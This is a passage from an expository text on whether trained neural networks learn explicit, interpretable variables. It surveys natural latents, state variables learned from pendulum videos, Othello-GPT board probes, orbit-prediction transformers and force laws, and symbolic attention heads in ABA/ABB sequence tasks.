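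Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because the two parts are independent once it is known. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's guarantee covers those choices only if her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

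The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. From the second batch, one can almost always tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. It follows that anyone who knows the coin's bias must also be able to tell, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

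Many image factors fail the redundancy condition. A patch from almost anywhere on a bicycle reveals its colour, but half an image does not reveal the position of a small disc in the other half. The guarantee also applies only to a latent as a whole, not to its separate components. If a pair of quantities is a natural latent, any invertible scrambling of the pair is one too, so Alice and Bob may be able to translate perfectly between their latents and still use different axes. They could separate the two quantities if each were natural over a different part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of learners to arrive at natural latents where they exist, because such latents are the most compact way to predict one part of the world from another, but they offer this as an intuition and did not test it on trained networks.

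### A double pendulum on video

For some physical systems, people already know a good set of variables, so we can compare them with what a network finds. A double pendulum is one swinging arm hung from the end of another. The angle and angular velocity of each arm, four numbers in all, describe its state at any moment. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), trained networks on videos of this and other systems without giving them these numbers.

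Kramer describes the method in *Learning state variables for physical systems*. An encoder and a decoder first learn to predict the next video frames from the current ones. The input is a pair of frames because a single image contains no information about speed. The encoder outputs many more numbers than are needed to describe the system, but the outputs for all the frames lie on a surface of lower dimension. An algorithm estimates that dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and sixteen times as many in four dimensions. A second encoder and decoder then compress the first encoder's output into as many variables as the surface has dimensions.

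The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, which laboratory director Hod Lipson called "close enough" in an announcement by Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded it to the nearest even number, 4, rather than to 5. Even numbers suit mechanical systems because each position has a corresponding velocity, but people supplied that knowledge of physics.

The estimates are less dependable when the correct answer is unknown. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang and Lipson (2024) reran the old method in a slightly different set-up and compared it with a new one, which favours variables that change smoothly over time.

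| System | Accepted number | Columbia Engineering | Zhang and Lipson, old method | Zhang and Lipson, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Air dancer (an inflatable tube figure) | unknown | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fireplace flames | unknown | 24 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

The new method was also much more accurate on an elastic double pendulum, which has six state variables. It gave 6.0, while the old method gave 4.5. For the flames, however, the three estimates differ by a factor of three, and there is no accepted value to check them against.

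Chen and colleagues then tried to name the four variables. According to Columbia Engineering, two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. For the other two, the researchers tried velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables but different ones.

Columbia Engineering concluded from this that there are alternative ways to describe the universe, and that the usual choice of variables may not be perfect. The impossibility theorem suggests a more ordinary explanation. If training determines how many variables the code needs but not which coordinates it uses, each restart will produce a different mixture of the same four quantities, and most mixtures will not match textbook variables. The theorem assumes independent factors, which angles and velocities need not be, but the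 same freedom to change coordinates exists here. Chen and colleagues could also estimate the angles and velocities from the four variables taken together, which fits this explanation better than the discovery of new quantities.

Unnamed variables work for prediction because prediction does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a rule F turns the pendulum's angles and velocities s into their values a moment later. If the learned variables are v = g(s), where g is invertible, then the rule g(F(g⁻¹(v))) predicts the next v, and the decoder can turn it into the same picture. Having only four variables also helps with long forecasts, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. Small errors in thousands of pixels can build up until the picture shows something no pendulum could do, which is much less likely with a code of four numbers. Chen and colleagues found that forecasts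 made with the small set of variables stayed stable over long periods.

Such a code makes the pendulum harder to reason about. The four numbers together hold the pendulum's state, but the code has no separate variable for the second arm's velocity. To find out what would happen if that arm stopped, an experimenter might have to change all four numbers at once, by amounts that depend on their current values. Kramer also points out that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

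Smoothness goes some way towards fixing this. The old method's variables often jump between one frame and the next, which angles and velocities do not do. Zhang and Lipson penalised such jumps during training and then searched for formulas linking the new variables to the known ones. For one of the double pendulum's variables they found

v = (0.2 sin(θ₁ − 0.34) + 0.47) sin(θ₁ − 0.17) + 0.047 (sin(θ₁ + 0.6) + 1) sin(θ₂ − 0.28) − 0.67,

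where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two arms. The term that contains θ₂ never exceeds 0.094 in size, so this variable mostly tracks the first arm. For the double pendulum, the average squared error of the fitted formulas was 0.007, compared with 0.26 for the old method's variables. Yet the new variables carried hardly more information about the known quantities than the old ones did (1.39 against 1.35 on the study's measure). The improvement was almost entirely in how simply people could write the relationship down. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports a similar contrast between smooth variables and the highly disorganised ones that training produces without such constraints.

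A preference for smoothness is an assumption about the world, and the impossibility theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. It suits swinging arms filmed at a high frame rate, but Zhang and Lipson warn that it may fail when observations are too far apart. Even for the pendulum, it brought the learned variables closer to the textbook ones without making them the same.

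## Board positions and planetary orbits behind sequences

The pendulum networks received pictures that showed every part of the system. A network that predicts the next item of a sequence often receives much less information. A list of moves in a board game does not show where the pieces are, and a list of planetary positions does not include the planets' speeds or the mass of their star. A programmer asked to continue either list would first work out this hidden state, then apply the rules of the game or the laws of motion to it. Researchers have used Othello and simulated orbits to test whether trained networks do anything similar.

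### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so its current colour may depend on many earlier moves.

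In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square played. The network received neither a board nor the rules, and its code for each square started out random, so nothing marked C4 as a neighbour of B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another network, trained without any games that open with C5 (about a quarter of the possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02% on new games.

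Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network it did hardly better than a linear probe, so its extra power alone does not explain its low error rate on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

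To test whether the network uses this board, they chose one disc and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as a different colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also receive unedited information and could otherwise restore the old colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the false inclusions and omissions. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. No training game could have contained those boards, so the computation that picks legal moves also works for new combinations of squares.

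### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave a much simpler description of the same network. It labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, which raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6%.

A linear probe cannot work out a disc's color from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a constant c for which am + bp + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The totals for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The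 totals for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, and therefore no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, which is why it scored well on black and white.

The old linear score also makes sense. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

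With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a multiple of one direction to the activation at each layer. Pushing towards "mine" turned an opponent's disc into the player's own and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, while pushing towards "empty" erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

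The network's representation of each square therefore comes close to being an explicit variable. It has three values, an experimenter can set it separately, and the predicted moves change accordingly. "Mine" is also as easy to name as "black". Li and colleagues missed the linear variable because they labelled discs black or white, as a spectator would. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs relative to the player can use one set of computations on every turn, while a black-and-white code would need two. A failed linear probe can therefore mean either that the network lacks the variable or that the investigator tested for the wrong one.

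### One board or many local rules

Reading the board accurately from the network does not show how the network computes it. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot pass a finished board from one move to the next. That would take a further layer for each move, up to 60 in all. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to assemble the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

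OthelloGPT seems to compute much of the board state using local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in an early layer. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the colours of the discs, so a move to A4 that captures discs along another line can also trigger it.

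Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree here is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board whose answers predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a move legal.

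They then switched off the neurons for one such line. With the squares nearest the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with only 0.76% of the positions where a different line made it legal. The neurons thus have the specific effect their rules predict, but in most positions the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

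Othello-GPT seems to have learned many separate versions of the trapping rule, whereas a programmer would write it once and apply it to every square and direction. Marcus's copying networks similarly had to learn each digit separately.

There is also good evidence that the board itself has a common format. A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector rₛ for each square, one vector f_c for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and a matrix B computed from the activation. The score for state c on square s is

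score = rₛᵀ B f_c.

This probe has 58% as many parameters as the linear one and is also 99% accurate. The three state vectors need just two dimensions, and the same three work for all 64 squares. Lee and colleagues could also change several squares at once by swapping state vectors, with almost no errors in the predicted moves.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Directions found with one game's probe worked nearly as well for editing the other game's board as that game's own directions, which suggests that the networks did not keep a separate board for each game.

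They also mixed ordinary Othello with a version in which scrambled tokens stood for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (identical directions would score 1). Rotating one set to best match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Applying a single rotation to the activations at almost any layer made the network continue an ordinary game with nearly perfect moves in the scrambled notation. The network's representation of the board's structure therefore does not depend on which tokens stand for the squares.

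These findings are compatible with the local rules. The rule neurons that detect legal moves take the states of squares as inputs, so a network can represent a single board and still use hundreds of special-purpose rules to compute and read it. Such a network has explicit variables but lacks the short, general rules that a program would use with them. Editing a square still works because every local rule that reads the square receives the new value. But finding out why the network predicted an illegal move may require checking many rules.

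The network does not always need the complete board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, leaving only 0.11 errors on average.

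How well a network learns the board also depends on its training games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on four-fifths of about 140,000 tournament games, keeping the rest for testing. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and even nonlinear probes mislabelled at least 9% of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a network trained on tournament games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems, presumably because it had far more games and no habitual openings to rely on. Other architectures can also learn the board. Chawla and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*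 (2025), which used new probing methods on several language models, as evidence that the result is robust.

### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a test that does not look inside the network. When a few examples fit many possible functions, a learner tends to settle on some kinds of function rather than others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned the Othello board should find functions of the board easy to learn. The inductive-bias probe checks this in six steps:

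1. Choose the state that the network may have learned, here the board.
2. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1. Different lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means continuing its training, on 100 labelled lists.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other lists.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
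6. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

If x and x′ are two lists of moves, φ(x) is the board that x leads to, and m(x) is the label that a copy predicts, the two scores are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every list the same label would respect the board perfectly without distinguishing any boards. The test only checks whether two lists lead to the same board, so it doesn't require choosing between "black" and "mine".

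The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, although its top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time. A network that started from random weights and received only the 100 examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore had not made the network more likely to learn functions of the board. The transformer scored only 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allow the same moves, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

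This result does not contradict the successful edits. Othello-GPT's activations contain more than the board, including which discs the last move turned over. Two lists of moves can end in the same board but differ in these other respects, and a network fine-tuned on 100 random labels may rely on any of them. A network can therefore have board variables without its outputs depending on the board alone. With more useful labels, the variables do seem to help. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether black or white had more discs. A transformer already trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

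### Accurate orbits and a strange law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues wanted to repeat a famous step in the history of science with a network in place of the scientists. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with the shapes of orbits.

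A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that repeats the last position.

For the inductive-bias probe, the labels were random linear functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

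They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force on a planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Symbolic regression does this by searching through combinations of variables, constants and operations, and favouring formulas that are both accurate and short. In this case it could use addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. For one sample of solar systems it returned

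F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂),

and for another it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of an oracle that received the true state.

Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer applies separate rules of thumb to different cases. Its force predictions may instead have followed no simple formula, since symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when none is good. The planets in these data have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) is practically constant.

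The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The transformer could not work out that mass from the positions, since the mass of a planet this light barely affects its own path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

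### Newton's force or Kepler's ellipses

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the evidence by changing the network under study. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force with a linear probe. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, but its encoding of mass survived.

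Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, because every star had the same mass. This fits the part of the original study that used only our solar system, but it fits the symbolic regressions less well, since Vafa and colleagues ran those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of many masses.

Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to the output of their linear probe and found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass. This is closer to Newton's law, but the probe's predictions were still off by about 25% on average. The two studies also measure different things. Even if a probe can read the force from the unchanged network, that is of little use to someone who loses the force when fine-tuning the network for a new task.

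Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, whose vector was initially random. Neighbouring intervals were therefore as unrelated as distant ones until training linked them. Even after training, a linear readout of the vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. This imprecision makes it difficult to compute a distance, let alone 1/r².

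Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so two positions are enough. In a network limited to two, a linear probe for the force explained 99.9% of the variance. In a network that could use 100, it explained about 90%. For the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit the pattern was reversed, with nearly 99.8% for the long history and about 90% for the short one.

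A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. This works better for long forecasts because fitting many points averages out the noise. Failing to find Newton's force in such a network doesn't show that it has no variables. As with "black" and "mine", the answer depends on which variable the investigator tests for.

The evidence here is weaker than for Othello because it rests on probes. Scores of 90% also show that each network holds a fair amount of information about the other one's variables. A network that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one already contains the acceleration as a weighted sum of the three, so a probe could find it even if the network never computed a force from the distance. To settle this, someone would have to change the proposed force or ellipse inside the network and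 check that the predicted path changes to match.

### Extracting a force law

Symbolic regression has recovered correct laws from a network designed for the purpose. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which treat a physical system as a set of objects and the connections between them. For particles that act on one another, such a network computes

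acceleration of particle i = φᵛ(xᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where xᵢ contains the properties of particle i, such as its position and mass. The learned function φᵉ produces a short list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that reach particle i, and a second learned function, φᵛ, turns the total into an acceleration.

This design matches the physics, in which the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others. Cranmer and colleagues also encouraged the network to use as few message components as possible. After training, the remaining components were weighted sums of the true force components rather than one-for-one matches, because φᵛ can undo any such mixing, just as a later layer can undo a rotation.

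Symbolic regression was then manageable, because φᵉ and φᵛ are separate functions with few inputs. Cranmer and colleagues recovered known force laws by fitting a formula to each function and putting the formulas into the network in place of the learned functions. The transformer trained on orbits has no part that deals with only one pair of bodies, so Vafa and colleagues had to fit their formulas to its final outputs.

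Unlike Hinton's family-tree network, the shared function φᵉ has inputs, xᵢ and xⱼ, that can stand for any two particles, and a new particle needs no new weights. The designers built in this structure rather than having the network learn it from data. They decided that the world consists of particles, that they interact in pairs and that the effects add up, so training only had to find the form of the interaction. Vafa and colleagues mention a later graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

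## Abstract roles in three-item sequences

The graph networks had built-in slots that any particle could fill. A much simpler task tests whether training alone can produce such slots. After "ga ti ga" and "li na li", the sequence "wo fe wo" continues the pattern and "wo fe fe" doesn't, because only "wo fe wo" has matching first and last syllables. Psychologists call the pattern in "wo fe wo" ABA and the one in "wo fe fe" ABB. A and B are roles that any syllable can fill. Knowing what usually follows "ga" doesn't help with "wo", so a learner has to notice which syllables are the same.

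### Infants and recurrent networks

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tried the task on seven-month-old infants. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each infant heard two minutes of sequences in one pattern, then new syllables in both patterns. Infants often look longer towards an unfamiliar sound, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when the pattern changed, by about 40% on average. A further experiment compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar one.

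The recurrent network that had failed to complete "a blicket is a" failed here too, because its weights for the new syllables were untrained. Describing syllables by phonetic features, such as whether a consonant is voiced, would let some learning carry over. To rule this out as an explanation of the infants' behaviour, the later experiments used test syllables that differed in features that had not varied in the training syllables. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants represent rules over placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Other researchers later disputed this conclusion and published networks that reproduced the infants' behaviour.

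The evidence from infants has become much weaker. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, played the original syllables to 96 infants in the Netherlands. On average, the infants looked for 6.60 seconds when the pattern changed and 6.52 when it did not. Visser and colleagues then tested infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using new recordings. For the 650 infants in the main analysis, the data were about 30 times more probable if the change of pattern had no effect than if it had one. A meta-analysis of 91 earlier studies had found a small average effect, but meta-analyses tend to find larger effects than replications planned jointly by many laboratories. The infants may have noticed the pattern without showing it in their gaze, but the 1999 result is no longer a good reason to believe that people handle abstract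 rules in their first year. The task is still useful for studying networks, because the answer depends only on which items match.

### Three kinds of attention head

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the task to Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. For instance, after "cup tree cup", "nine door nine" and "lamp fish", the correct answer would be "lamp". The model was right 95% of the time.

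The explanation that Yang and colleagues propose depends on how attention works. At each position, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key from each position up to that point. It then collects a mixture of further lists, called values, mostly from the positions whose keys match the query best. The proposed mechanism has three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last item of each example. At the second "cup", the query matches the key of the first "cup". The value that the head collects mainly contains the position of that first "cup" within its example, and little about the word. The result amounts to "same as the first item", which is role A.
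2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the roles of the items that completed the earlier examples. Both were A, so the predicted role is A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the item with role A in the unfinished example and copy its word, "lamp".

Yang and colleagues compare retrieval to dereferencing, in which a program uses an address to fetch the value stored there.

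To find heads that carry roles and not words, they paired each prompt with one that used the same words in a different order. The partner of the prompt above is "tree cup cup", "door nine nine" and "fish lamp", which follows ABB. Each example still ends in the same word, and the correct answer is still "lamp". If a head carries words, copying its output from the partner into the original prompt should make no difference. If it carries roles, the original prompt now receives role B, and the answer should change to "fish". Yang and colleagues measured the effect as

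s = (patched score for "fish" − patched score for "lamp") − (original score for "fish" − original score for "lamp"),

where the scores are the numbers that the model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If "lamp" led by 6 points before the swap and "fish" led by 2 after it, s would be 8.

Swaps in early layers had this effect mostly at the last item of each example, and swaps in middle layers had it at the end of the prompt. A separate test, which kept the rule the same but exchanged the two words of the unfinished example, revealed heads in later layers that carry the word itself. In each case, fairly few heads accounted for the effect, and they attended to the positions that the three-stage account predicts.

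Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

The symbolic induction heads in the middle stage seem to be heads that researchers had already identified as producing function vectors, which are activations that represent the task shown in a prompt's examples. Across all the heads in the model, scores for symbolic induction had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for producing function vectors. Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The correlation between the scores for those two functions was only 0.13.

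An expanded version of the study covered 13 models. It found good evidence for the mechanism in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but not in the older GPT-2 models, which also performed poorly on the task.

The mechanism can be present in a model that gets most answers wrong. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt increased. The effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold from one example to ten. Accuracy with one example rose from 17% to 88% when Wessel copied in activations from runs with a different number of examples. Low accuracy on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks abstract roles.

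### Swapping a role

Pretrained models are trained on too much text to tell which part of it led to these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small networks from scratch, mostly transformers with the design of GPT-2 Small (12 layers with 12 heads each). Each prompt had one complete example and two further tokens, such as "cup tree cup lamp fish", and the network had to predict the sixth token. Every prompt used a new random set of four distinct, arbitrary tokens.

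These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. At the last position, a network stores the two tokens of the unfinished example along separate sets of directions, and its output layer reads from only one set. The network applies one rule by leaving both tokens in place, and the other by rotating the activation in its middle layers so that the unread token moves to the directions the output layer reads.

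Results from linear probes fit this account. Li and Webb always used the same two tokens in the unfinished example, in either order, and trained probes on ABA prompts to identify which token was the correct answer. The correct answer is the token with role A in ABA prompts and the token with role B in ABB prompts. When tested on ABB prompts, probes from the first five layers always picked the token with role A, while probes from the last five layers always picked the correct answer.

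Li and Webb's main measure is an intervention on the role. Let z be the residual stream at the last item of the complete example, in one layer. They averaged z over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens to get e_B. To change the role in a new ABA prompt, they set

z ← z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once, and for an ABB prompt they exchanged e_A and e_B. This leaves the part of z that depends on the particular token unchanged. The flip rate is

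flip rate = (prompts whose answer becomes the one the other rule would give) ÷ (prompts tested).

A network with a role variable should have a flip rate near 100%, because the same vector change should work for any tokens. Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways and generally measured the flip rate when the network's accuracy reached 95%.

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
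|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for 200 prompts is the least surprising, because those networks simply memorised their training data and failed on new prompts.

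The experiment on role bias is more informative. At 100% bias, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. If "cup" is always an A, an example that ends in "cup" must follow ABA, so a network can identify the rule without comparing any tokens. Networks trained this way still answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts therefore cannot show whether a network has roles.

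Li and Webb then reversed the bias at test time, so tokens that had always been A appeared as B and vice versa. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when they had trained at 100% bias, as expected if they relied on the tokens' usual roles. Networks with larger vocabularies did well at every level of bias. Learning the usual roles of thousands of tokens is presumably harder than learning to compare two of them.

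A similar calculation may explain the effect of vocabulary size. With 50 tokens there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete examples, so a network could memorise which rule each one follows. With 500 tokens there are almost half a million. The effect of the number of rules is harder to interpret because the examples also became longer. The two rules were the usual patterns of three tokens, while the ten rules were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCCC.

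Networks with small vocabularies did develop roles if trained for long enough. With 50 tokens, the standard transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it reached 95% accuracy, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller transformer, with two layers and half a million parameters, took longer to reach 95% accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also found that a two-layer model can learn abstract templates.

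A high flip rate does not require attention, although attention looks well suited to this task because it compares items directly. When Li and Webb removed various features of the transformer, the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the codes of all the tokens side by side, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer (40,000 against 20,000), and how it computes the roles is unknown. Diverse data also led to symbol-like mechanisms in a second task, which required networks to link entities to attributes.

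### Symbols absent from training

The perceptron's success does not answer Marcus's objection about new items, because Li and Webb's test prompts contained only new combinations of tokens from the training data.

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) analysed this harder case mathematically. Their simplest task is to label a pair of symbols +1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. A network might train on AA, BB and AB, and then have to label CC and CD. They proved that multilayer perceptrons fail at this however much training data they have. Roughly, a perceptron treats two strings as similar if they have the same symbol in the same place. CC shares no symbol with AA or AB, so it is equally similar to both. A transformer can succeed because attention also compares the symbols within a string, and the two symbols of CC match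 just as those of AA do.

For tasks of this kind, where the answer is a number, they proved that a sufficiently wide transformer learns the rule for unseen symbols. With high probability, its error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If all symbols are equally common, ρ is proportional to how many there are, so halving the second term takes four times as many symbols. The proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer of attention, in which only the final weights change during training. In practice, even very basic tasks needed what Boix-Adserà and colleagues call "astonishingly large training data". Adding one trainable number to each head, which makes it easier to detect matching symbols, reduced the amount by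 about a factor of ten.

Completing an ABA sequence is harder still, because the network has to output the new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the network only has to repeat its input. They proved that as the lists of numbers representing the tokens get longer, early training stops improving performance on unseen symbols. Each training step changes the weights along the directions of the symbols in the training data. In many dimensions, a new symbol's direction is almost perpendicular to all of these, so the changes hardly affect it. This resembles Marcus's explanation of why his networks could not copy a digit that had always been 0. Adding one trainable number per head again solves the problem, by letting the head pass on a token's vector unchanged.

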